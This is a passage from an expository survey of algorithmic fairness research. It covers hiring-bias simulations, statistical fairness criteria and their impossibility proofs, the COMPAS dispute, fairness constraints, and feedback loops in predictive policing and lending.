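Hardy, Tey and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in context*, modelled hiring instead of promotion and estimated the size of the bias by combining recent experiments. In these experiments, people rated job candidates who varied in gender and qualifications. On average, being a woman lowered a candidate's rating by 0.30 standard deviations (d = −0.30), while being better qualified raised it by 1.61 (d = 1.61). By the formula above, gender alone would explain about 2% of the variation in ratings, and qualifications would explain about 39%. The figure for gender is between the two levels that Martell and his co-authors had tried.

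Gender can substantially affect who gets a job even when qualifications affect ratings much more. If ratings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and two candidates compete for one job, a better-qualified man gets a higher rating than a less-qualified woman 91% of the time. A better-qualified woman gets a higher rating than a less-qualified man only 82% of the time, so her risk of losing to a weaker candidate is twice as high, at 18% rather than 9%.

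Hardy and colleagues put the two measured values into a large simulation of recruitment, evaluation and selection. Bias of this size produced enough discrimination and lost productivity to matter in practice. The amount of both depended on conditions such as the accuracy of the assessment, but even extremely accurate assessments did not eliminate either. The remaining bias also undermined efforts to recruit more women.

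A simpler calculation shows roughly how large such effects can be. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women of equal ability apply for 200 jobs, and the ratings would be perfectly accurate except that every woman loses 0.30 standard deviations:

- **Discrimination.** The employer hires 126 men and 74 women instead of 100 of each. The bias costs 26 women a job, and the ratio of selection rates is 0.59. If there were 1,000 jobs instead of 200, the ratio would be 0.79, because a less selective employer draws on more of the middle of the curve.
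- **Recruitment.** With the same cut-off, the employer would need about 170 female applicants for every 100 male ones just to hire equal numbers.
- **Productivity.** The average ability of the people hired falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. If one standard deviation of performance is worth $20,000 a year, the employer loses a little under $400 a year per person hired.

The bias costs the employer little because the men it wrongly hires are only slightly less able than the women it wrongly rejects. The losses could still add up to a large sum in a company that hires thousands of people. But an unbiased competitor would gain only a slight advantage, so competition is unlikely to remove a bias of this size quickly.

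### How much the assumptions decide

In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) rebuilt the 1996 model to examine the possible objection that a simulation merely restates its assumptions. They found that men's advantage took decades of ordinary promotion rounds to build up. It also required a constant gap in average ratings, an equal spread of ratings among men and women, and random departures at a low, constant rate. The bias did less damage when more people left, or when leaving was more closely related to performance.

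Meldgin and colleagues also found that differences in the spread of ratings can often matter more than differences in the average. Suppose men and women have the same average rating, but the standard deviation of men's ratings is 20% larger. Women then make up 50% of the top half but only 28% of the top 2%, lower than the 38% that results from a 1% bias. The researchers suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers may help women more than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations. Whether this is good advice depends partly on why the spreads differ. If managers are reluctant to give women the highest marks, men's ratings will be more spread out even if men's abilities are not, and the remedy would be to correct the evaluations.

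Hardy and colleagues answered part of the objection by taking their parameters from data, so nobody can say that they invented the bias. Other assumptions are still open to question. People who rate a candidate in an experiment may behave differently from managers who have worked with someone for years, and an experiment on hiring provides no information about who will quit. Some organisations may even be biased in favour of women. In *Investigating the glass ceiling* (1994), Powell and Butterfield studied real promotion decisions for top management jobs in a US federal department and found that gender worked to women's advantage. One department is weak evidence about employers in general, but a model with a fixed bias against women would have been wrong about this department.

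Researchers can check uncertain assumptions with sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning the model with different values to see whether the conclusion changes. Ionescu and colleagues did this with a simulated dating site that began with 300 users and ran for 2,000 rounds. They took some settings from earlier studies and varied others, such as how strongly users initially favoured their own race. Some changes to the site reduced users' tendency to form long-term relationships within their own race by as much as 10%, but the benefit depended on what the researchers assumed about the surrounding society. They varied these settings one at a time, which can miss effects that appear only when two assumptions are wrong together.

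The tests of the promotion model support the direction of the original result better than its size. A persistent bias against a group lowers its share of the top jobs if nothing offsets it, but by how much depends on turnover, the spread of ratings and the number of levels. To estimate the effect in a real company, a researcher would need the company's records of ratings, promotions and departures, and would have to check the model's forecasts against later promotions.

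## Statistical definitions of fairness and the proofs that they conflict, 2012 to 2024

Martell and his co-authors knew how biased their simulated company was because they had chosen the bias. Someone examining a real scoring system from outside usually sees only its scores or decisions, people's group membership, and what later happened to them. In the 2010s computer scientists tried to define fairness mostly in terms of those facts, in some cases reinventing criteria from the 1970s. They soon proved that several of their definitions conflict.

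### Criteria that compare groups

D = 1 means that a rule selects a person, Y = 1 means that the person is truly qualified, and S is the person's score. P stands for probability. Each criterion in the table requires a quantity to be equal in groups A and B.

| Criterion | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D = 1 given A) = P(D = 1 given B) | Both groups have the same selection rate |
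| Equal opportunity | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 given Y = 1, B) | Qualified people have the same chance in both groups |
| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, and P(D = 1 given Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 given Y = 0, B) | Qualified people have the same chance in both groups, and so do unqualified people |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 given D = 1, B) | Selected people are equally likely to be qualified |
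| Calibration | P(Y = 1 given S = s, A) = P(Y = 1 given S = s, B) for every score s | A given score means the same in both groups |

The screening tool in the worked pool satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds but fails demographic parity and predictive parity.

The best argument for demographic parity is that anyone can check it without knowing who is qualified. The check needs only a count of who applied and who was selected, which prejudiced managers can't distort as they can performance reviews. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it suited to hiring and university admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, describe two ways it can go wrong. An employer with little data on group B could choose carefully from group A and take 50 people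 from B at random. The selection rates would match, but only about 15 of the 50 recruits from B would be qualified. Demographic parity also forbids selecting exactly the people who are qualified, 50 from A and 30 from B.

Hardt and his co-authors proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds instead, both of which allow a perfectly accurate rule. Equal opportunity protects the people with the strongest claim to be selected, but it ignores mistakes about everyone else, some of which do harm. Suppose a lender approves 80% of reliable borrowers in each of two groups, but 20% of future defaulters in group A and 60% in group B. The lender satisfies equal opportunity, yet a larger share of B's future defaulters end up with the fees and damaged credit records that follow a default.

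That lender would fail equalized odds, and so would a tool that is accurate only for the majority. To show what equalized odds misses, Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary worlds. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's financial record with a marker of ancestry, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it is the person's income, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Many people would object to the ancestry score and accept the income score. But the scores, outcomes and groups have an identical statistical pattern in both worlds, so every criterion in the table gives the same result for both.

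Predictive parity matters to whoever relies on the decision, because if recruits from both groups are equally likely to be qualified, a manager has no statistical reason to trust one group less. But a rule can meet this criterion while rejecting most of a group. For example, it might select 50 people from A, 40 of them qualified, and 5 people from B, 4 of them qualified. Precision is 80% in both groups, but the rule turns away 26 of the 30 qualified people in B.

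Calibration gives the same assurance for scores. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that without calibration, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But calibration does not guarantee predictive parity once someone sets a cut-off. If an employer hires everyone who scores at least 60%, and most recruits from group A scored 90% while most from group B scored 60%, precision will differ between the groups.

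*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that a calibrated score can also serve deliberate discrimination, using the example of a bank that scores people only by neighbourhood. Suppose 5% of borrowers default in one district and 20% in another, regardless of group, and most of group B lives in the second district. The scores are calibrated, but if the bank rejects anyone with a risk above 10%, it turns away everyone in the second district, including the 80% who would repay. The bank could have identified many of them from their incomes and credit histories, but it chose not to use that information.

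### Criteria that compare individuals

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors, starts from the principle that a rule should treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y, individual fairness requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d(x, y) measures how much the two people differ in ways relevant to the task, M(x) is the set of probabilities that the rule gives x each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two applicants differ by 0.1, for instance, their chances of being hired can differ by at most ten percentage points.

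The formula protects a qualified person in B from an employer that fills B's places at random, which comparing selection rates would not do. But it is difficult to find a suitable d, the measure of similarity between applicants. An employer that measures similarity by the prestige of applicants' universities can reject able people from less prestigious ones and still satisfy the formula. Hardt and his co-authors cited this difficulty as a reason to work with outcomes instead.

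*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, asks what would have happened to the same person with a different protected trait. For someone with trait a and other observed features x, the criterion requires

P(D(a) = 1 given x, a) = P(D(a′) = 1 given x, a),

where D(a′) is the decision the person would have received if the trait had been a′. This involves more than editing one entry on a form. If belonging to B led to a worse school, and the school lowered a test score, then the imagined person from A would have a higher score too. A counterfactually fair rule has to compensate for that.

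The strongest reason to prefer counterfactual fairness is that it deals with how a disparity arises, which the criteria in the table cannot do. But applying it requires a causal model. If applicants from B score five points lower on a test, an analyst who attributes the gap to biased marking will add five points, while one who attributes it to differences in preparation that group membership did not cause will add none. The two imaginary worlds of Hardt and his co-authors show that data on scores and outcomes may not settle such a dispute. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), by the researchers who wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, warns that a notion of fairness at odds with the real causes can lead to undesirable outcomes.

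Researchers have also disputed whether the criterion adds anything new. Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued in 2022 that it is basically demographic parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects that claim. The two coincide in simple cases, such as when the groups are alike in everything that the protected trait did not cause. A rule that ignores the trait's effects will then select the same share of each group. But real applicants may differ in other ways, for example because an employer advertised to experienced people in one group and to beginners in the other.

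### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 a conflict between two of these criteria became a public controversy. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Its article *Machine Bias* reported that overall error rates were similar across races but the kinds of error were very different.

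"Positive" now means that the tool rated someone a higher risk, so a false positive is an injury to the defendant. With a score of 5 or more counted as higher risk, ProPublica's data give these figures:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Arrested again, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Not arrested again, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
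| Not arrested again, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe rejected this conclusion. *Response to ProPublica*, issued under the name equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, defends the tool on the grounds that precision was similar for both races, as was the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender.

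ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated correctly. They counted the same 805 Black and 349 white defendants whom COMPAS had wrongly flagged, but divided by different totals. ProPublica divided by everyone who was not arrested again, which is the relevant group for a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the risk of being flagged. For its precision figures, Northpointe divided by everyone with a higher-risk rating, which is the relevant group for a judge deciding how far to trust that rating.

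Northpointe also criticised ProPublica for including defendants with less than two years of follow-up in one analysis. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the method used in that analysis takes time into account. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a bigger problem. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whom a consistent cut-off date would have excluded, which raised the two-year reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. This error distorts precision but has little effect on false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

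The error rates still differed substantially when Chouldechova counted only scores of 8 or more as higher risk, rather than using the cutoff of 5, which some critics thought was too low. She also showed that if a higher-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average sentences of two groups differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in their chances of getting that rating. With ProPublica's figures and a rating that adds 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve an average of about 2.6 months longer (0.214 × 12) than white defendants who would not reoffend.

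### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova proved that no adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied both sides while the groups' reoffending rates differed. The proof only requires rearranging the earlier formula for precision. With p for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for precision, it becomes

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. In the worked pool, suppose precision and the true positive rate must both be 0.8. For A, with a base rate of 0.5, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. For B, with a base rate of 0.3, it is 0.43 × 0.25 × 0.8, or about 0.086. The tool would have to select six unqualified people from B instead of 14.

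In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had matched the average for the two races combined in both precision (62%) and the share of reoffenders it flagged (65%), its false positive rates would still have been 43% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in recorded arrests. This calculation can't separate how much of that difference reflects behaviour from how much reflects policing.

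Kleinberg and his co-authors proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

1. Scores are calibrated within each group, so that out of all the people in a group with a score of 70%, 70% are qualified.
2. Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
3. Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The reason fits in a few lines. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of qualified people in it, so

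(1 − p)x + py = p, and therefore x ÷ (1 − y) = p ÷ (1 − p).

The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs if their base rates differ. The only exception in that case is x = 0 and y = 1, meaning every unqualified person scores 0% and every qualified person scores 100%. If the base rates are equal, the fairness conditions are easy to satisfy, but satisfying them may not be useful, since giving everyone the same score would be enough.

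Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the closer the three conditions come to holding exactly, the closer the data must come to allowing perfect prediction or having equal base rates. These results apply however the scores are produced, so a human judge who estimates probabilities faces the same limits as a program.

Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a related reason. Under equalized odds,

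gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (TPR − FPR).

In the pool, the gap is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12 points (50% versus 38%). A better tool widens the gap, reaching 20 points if the tool is perfect. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people equally often, which would make it useless for telling them apart.

### Reducing a gap with thresholds and constraints

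An organisation that has settled on one criterion can often meet it. Hardt and his co-authors showed how to do so by changing only the step that turns the model's scores into decisions. For equal opportunity, the organisation picks a threshold for each group so that the same share of qualified people pass in each group. Many pairs of thresholds achieve this, and the organisation uses the pair with the lowest expected loss.

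Equalized odds is harder because two rates have to match at once. Suppose a tool selects 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified people in A, but is less accurate for B, at 70% and 30%. If the employer can't improve the tool for B, it can make it worse for A by ignoring it for a random third of A's applicants and tossing a coin for them instead. The rates for A become

⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 50% = 70% and ⅔ × 20% + ⅓ × 50% = 30%.

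The employer now hires five fewer qualified people from A and five more unqualified ones, and nobody in B is better off. Hardt and his co-authors defend the criterion partly on grounds of incentives, because the organisation bears the losses from inaccurate predictions and, unlike the applicants, can collect better data.

They estimated the costs with 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided among Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The imaginary lender made money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. Its profit was highest when it set a separate threshold for each race at that level. Other policies earned these shares of the maximum:

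- one threshold for everyone: 99.3%
- equal opportunity: 92.8%
- equalized odds: 80.2%
- demographic parity: 69.8%

When one threshold applied to everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than their white or Asian counterparts. Equal opportunity removed that gap and reduced profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. These figures come from one market with a strict cutoff for profitability, and a more accurate score would lower the cost of equal opportunity.

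Separate thresholds require the organisation to know each applicant's group and to act on it, which Title VII forbids employers to do with test scores. A fairness constraint works earlier, while the program is learning. In a common version, the program minimises

error rate + λ × gap between groups,

where λ is the price of each unit of unfairness. Suppose one rule gets 10% of cases wrong and leaves a 20-point gap, while another gets 12% wrong and leaves a 5-point gap. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.120 and 0.125, so the program picks the more accurate rule. With λ = 0.2 they are 0.14 and 0.13, and it picks the fairer one. The designer raises λ until the gap is small enough. The finished rule need not use group membership as an input, though it can still rely on proxies.

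### An objection to equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that organisations should not try to equalise these rates at all. They would rather estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. For a judge deciding whom to detain before trial, the threshold is

cost of detaining someone ÷ benefit of preventing a crime.

If society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, the threshold is 25%.

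A single threshold produces different error rates when risk is distributed differently in two groups, even if every risk estimate is exactly right. Suppose that in group A, 80 of 100 defendants have a 10% risk of reoffending and 20 have a 40% risk, while group B has 50 of each. A judge detains everyone with a 40% risk. In A, 84 people would not reoffend and the judge detains 12 of them, or 14%. In B, 75 would not reoffend and the judge detains 30 of them, or 40%, despite applying the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality, because discrimination shows up in how a judge treats people close to the threshold, while error rates also count people far from it.

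Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated what equal false positive rates would require in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They took 25% as the best detention threshold for everyone, and found that the best way to equalise the rates was to use 17% for one race and 31% for the other. They assign the 17% threshold to Black defendants, but this must be a slip, since a lower threshold would detain more of them and widen the gap. It also contradicts their conclusion that the standard would be too strict for white defendants and too lenient for Black defendants, exposing Black communities to more crime.

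False positive rates can also improve for bad reasons. If a judge detains 40 of the 100 people in a group who would not reoffend, the rate is 40%. If police then arrest another 100 low-risk people from that group for minor drug offences and the judge releases them all, the rate falls to 20%, although the group is worse off. Corbett-Davies and Goel could equalise the rates in Broward County by making the risk estimates for Black defendants less accurate, until they were barely better than chance.

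"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" also argues against leaving out protected traits. Women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60% of the time, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason.

The argument is convincing that a gap in error rates does not prove discrimination, and Hardt and his co-authors had said that violating their criterion proves nothing by itself. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the gap. In the example, people in B who would not reoffend are still nearly three times as likely to be locked up, and a society may want to reduce that burden even if no judge is at fault. The single threshold also depends on accurate estimates of risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrests are a biased record of crime, particularly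 for minor offences, and that the costs of detention may differ between people.

### Settling for near-equality

The impossibility proofs concern exact equality, which few organisations need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculated how much room a small tolerance creates. They began with false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If base rates differ by Δ and each measure may differ between groups by up to g, with Δ at least 2g, then the share of all combinations of the two error rates that can meet the conditions is

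4g/Δ − 4g²/Δ².

When base rates differ by 20 points, 19% of the combinations remain possible with a tolerance of one point, and 75% with a tolerance of five points. Many of these combinations describe tools nobody would want, such as one that is wrong half the time.

Replacing accuracy with precision brings back the conflict that Chouldechova identified, but allowing a tolerance helps there too. If a tool for the worked pool had a precision of 85% for A and 80% for B, and found 78% of qualified people in A and 82% in B, her formula would give false positive rates of 13.8% and 8.8%. The two groups would then be within five points of each other on all three measures. But the employer would need a more accurate tool than its present one, which is right about only 80% of each group.

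Bell and colleagues then looked at real data on exams, loans, diabetes and American households. For 32 combinations of an outcome and a protected or social trait, they checked whether any selection of people would satisfy all three conditions within a small margin without reducing precision. They found such a selection for 29 of them, and it was easier to find when base rates were near 50%. In a German-language exam in Ukraine, the base rates for rural and urban pupils were 27% and 9%, and no selection met the conditions. In data on American travel times, the largest racial gap was slightly wider, at 21 points, but the base rates were between 49% and 69%, and selections of anywhere from 5% to 55% of people met the conditions.

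This experiment shows only that suitable selections exist. The researchers' program chose people using their true outcomes, which no employer or lender can do, and they did not establish how to train a model to find such a selection. They also found that near-equality is easier to achieve when an organisation selects few people, which they attribute to higher precision. Part of the effect may come from measuring gaps in percentage points. Suppose a tool selects 20 people from each of two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 50% and 30%, and 16 of each 20 are qualified. It selects 3.2% of the qualified people in the first group and 5.3% in the second. The gap is about two percentage points, but qualified people in the second group are two-thirds more likely to be selected.

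### Changing the base rates

The proofs also take base rates as fixed. If B's base rate in the worked example rose from 30% to 50%, the existing tool would select half of each group with a precision of 80%, and the fairness definitions would no longer conflict. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) examined whether an employer could bring about such a change through its hiring policy, given that people train for jobs they have a chance of getting.

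In the first model, the employer cannot both close the skill gap between the two groups of workers and give them equal error rates. The employer sees one interview score for each worker, and workers in the disadvantaged group start with lower skills or pay more for training. To close the gap, the employer has to give that group a stronger incentive to train, which requires a different hiring threshold, but equal error rates require the same threshold for both groups.

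The second model gives workers several skills, only some of which training can improve. The employer can encourage the disadvantaged group to train by adjusting how much the improvable skills count. It can then use the fixed skills to equalize the error rates, because rewarding them does not affect anyone's decision to train. With enough skills of both kinds, many policies produce equal base rates, selection rates, error rates and precision in the long run. In a simulation with new workers, the gaps came close to zero but did not vanish.

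Somerstep and colleagues proved this only for bell-shaped skill distributions, a simple formula for the cost of training, and one kind of disadvantage at a time, although their simulation included two. The employer also has to know how workers will respond to its policy. Their rule gives the same skills different weights depending on the applicant's group, so an American employer that used it could face the same legal objection as one with separate thresholds, even though Somerstep and colleagues describe the result as reform without unequal treatment.

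## Decisions that change the people they judge: feedback loops and delayed harm, 2016 to 2026

A feedback loop is a process in which today's decisions alter the people or data that later decisions depend on. For example, a loan can improve or ruin a borrower's credit record, and police patrols find crimes that nobody would otherwise have recorded. Most of the criteria and proofs in the previous section treat applicants and data as fixed, so they leave out these effects. From 2016, researchers used simulations and simple mathematical models to work out when feedback loops make unfairness worse, and whether a constraint that looks fair today still helps a group later.

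### Police patrols that create their own evidence

The American company PredPol sold software that predicts where crime will occur. Its published algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes and treats each crime as a shock that makes more crimes likely in the same area for a while:

predicted rate = background rate + the sum, over past incidents, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the incident).

Here θ sets how many further crimes follow from each incident, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Race is not an input, and the company has argued that this removes the risk of civil rights violations.

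In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) tested the algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. No complete record of crime exists to compare with police data, so they built a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics and estimated its drug use from a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police records showed about 200 times more drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas than in the rest of Oakland.

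They then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it would have sent extra police to each part of the city. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. Lum and Isaac concluded that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". In a second simulation, they assumed that officers sent to a targeted area would find 20% more crime there, and added these crimes to the data for later days. The algorithm then estimated an increasingly high probability that most crime was in the places it had already targeted.

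PredPol replied, in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not predict drug crimes, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) noted that the Oakland study did not use predictions made for a police force, and that few independent reviews existed because companies had not published their raw data. The study is therefore weak evidence of what PredPol did in the cities that bought it, but better evidence of what the algorithm does with records that reflect where police have looked. Even so, the 20% figure was an assumption, and a national survey may not describe Oakland accurately.

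*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses how extreme such a loop can become. In its simplest model, one officer covers two regions, and each recorded crime is a ball in an urn, red for region A and black for region B.

1. Each day, draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching region, and put the ball back.
2. If the officer finds a crime there, add another ball of the same colour.
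3. Repeat the next day with the new mix of balls.

The officer has no prejudices and finds crime at its true rate. Each region's share of patrols should match its share of crime. If both regions have the same crime rate, patrols should split evenly, but they settle at a random split whose odds depend on the starting records. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

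If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, the officer eventually goes only to B. To see why, let x be A's share of the balls. Its share of new balls is, on average,

0.10x ÷ (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)),

which is smaller than x unless x is already 0 or 1. So A's share keeps falling, and as it falls the officer has fewer chances to find crime there.

This can take a very long time. If each region starts with 100 records and chance plays no part, B would need about 200,000 records before it had twice as many as A. It would need only 400 if its crime rate were double A's. Discarding old records, as PredPol does, speeds this up because new records then count for more.

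Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with the Oakland data, removing 1% of the balls each day. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 balls and had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug crimes a day. In proportion to those crimes, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them.

Police records also include crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where officers are. Giving these crimes half the weight reduces the error but does not remove it. By the researchers' formula, the first area would get about 60% of patrols, far closer to 56.7% than to 100%. But they assume that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate. They still found signs of runaway feedback when they simulated PredPol itself with many reported crimes in the data.

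### Correcting the records

The correction that Ensign and colleagues propose is to discard some of the crimes that officers discover, and to discard more of them from places that officers visit often. Suppose two regions have equal crime rates, but A gets 90% of patrols and B gets 10%. Officers will record nine times as many crimes in A. If the department drops 90% of A's discovered crimes and 10% of B's, the amounts that remain are proportional to

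0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B.

The program now treats the two regions as equal. In the urn, the same correction is to draw a second ball after the officer finds a crime and add a new ball only if the two colours differ. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people they were more likely to sample. Crimes reported by residents do not need this correction.

A police department could apply this correction to PredPol without changing the software, because it only requires filtering the input data. In 300 simulated years with the correction, the shares of patrols fluctuated widely around the correct values.

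The correction accounts for where officers are sent, but not for how they behave there. If A and B have equal drug crime but officers record offences twice as readily in A, the corrected program will estimate that A has twice as much. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail if discovered and reported crimes do not follow true crime rates, and they studied only two regions. They expect similar loops in hiring and lending, where a program receives feedback only about the people it accepts.

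### Loans that lower credit scores

Decisions can also change people directly. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a group's credit scores after a lender adopts a fairness constraint. In their main example, repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and defaulting removes 150. For someone who repays with probability p, the expected change is

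75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above two thirds. A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying adds 52.5 points on average, while a loan to someone with a 30% chance removes 82.5.

If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even on people with an 80% chance of repaying. Borrowers break even at two thirds, so everyone who gets a loan from a profit-maximising lender can expect their score to rise. Such a lender may refuse people who would benefit, but it won't lower any group's average score.

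A constraint can take lending past the point where it helps. Suppose group A has 900 people, of whom 540 have a 90% chance of repaying and 360 have a 50% chance. Group B has 100 people: 20 with a 90% chance, 20 with a 70% chance and 60 with a 30% chance. The lender maximises its profit under each policy, with these results for B:

| Policy | Loans to group B | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
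| No constraint | 20 | +10.5 |
| Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) | 40 | +12.0 |
| Demographic parity (equal selection rates) | 60 | −4.5 |

Without a constraint, the lender accepts 60% of A and 20% of B. Demographic parity requires the same acceptance rate for both groups. Lowering A's rate would give up many profitable loans, so the lender keeps it at 60% and accepts 20 people in B who have only a 30% chance of repaying. If the groups were the same size, bad loans to B would cost the lender more, and it would choose a common rate of 40% or less. Liu and colleagues proved that this kind of harm is most likely when the disadvantaged group is a small part of the population.

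They then used the same 2003 credit scores as Hardt and his co-authors, for a population that was 18% Black and 82% white. When a default cost the lender four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it by about as much as unconstrained lending did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender was so cautious that neither constraint lowered that average.

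Equal opportunity can lower a group's average score in cases where demographic parity raises it, so it is not always the safer of the two. It can even result in fewer loans to a disadvantaged group than no constraint would, if creditworthiness varies widely within that group. Suppose a small part of the group is very creditworthy and the rest is not. The lender may already be accepting a larger share of this group's reliable borrowers than of the other group's, and equalising the two rates can then mean accepting fewer borrowers from the disadvantaged group.

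These results depend heavily on the assumed penalties. If a default removed only 75 points, the borrower's break-even point would be one half. If it removed 300, the break-even point would be 80%, the same as the lender's. The model also covers only a single round and assumes that a refusal leaves people's scores unchanged on average. If refusal also lowers scores, lending to riskier people becomes easier to justify. Some borrowers lose points even when the average score rises. Under equal opportunity in the example, eight of the 40 borrowers in B would be expected to default and lose 150 points each.

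A lender that underestimates a group's ability to repay will lend too little to that group, so a constraint that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest directly maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In the example, the lender would make 40 loans to B without having to match any rate in A. It would need a good forecast of how a loan will affect each borrower, which is harder to obtain than a selection rate.

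### Constraints that break a harmful loop

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, reached a more favourable conclusion about demographic parity by modelling hiring over many rounds. In their model, two groups have the same spread of natural ability, but one has a worse reputation, meaning that fewer of its members have recently done well in skilled jobs. Because of this, the group's next generation has fewer resources and connections, which makes education harder to get. Fewer of them then qualify, which keeps the reputation low.

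The gap between groups persists even if an employer treats everyone with the same education alike. Members of the disadvantaged group need greater ability to reach the same level of education, so fewer of them pass a common threshold.

Hu and Chen model a labour market with two stages. Workers first compete for temporary jobs, where employers must hire the same share of each group. They later move to a permanent market, where employers can hire whoever has the best record. Applying the constraint at the start gives more members of the disadvantaged group a chance to build a record. Their success improves the group's reputation, which makes it easier for later members to get an education.

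The researchers proved that the groups converge to equal outcomes whatever their starting reputations, because each round multiplies the gap by a number below one. If that number were 0.8, a gap of 20 percentage points would fall below one point after 14 rounds. By then, employers who wanted only the best workers would choose equal shares anyway, so the constraint would no longer affect them.

If employers want more skilled workers than they can find, this outcome can make some people better off and nobody worse off. Employers gain able workers they would have missed, and the people from the advantaged group who no longer get temporary jobs would not have been good enough for the permanent ones. But this comparison only covers permanent jobs, and the people who miss out on temporary jobs still lose something. The convergence proof also requires that a gap in reputation never produce a larger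 gap in qualifications, and Hu and Chen do not guarantee fair outcomes before convergence.

A simpler model shows the loop more plainly. Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, imagined 100 people in a protected group, 200 other people and 50 places. In each round, the 50 people with the highest scores succeed, and a perfectly accurate program selects exactly those people. Each group's average score then changes as follows:

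next average = (1 − α) × current average + β × share of the group selected.

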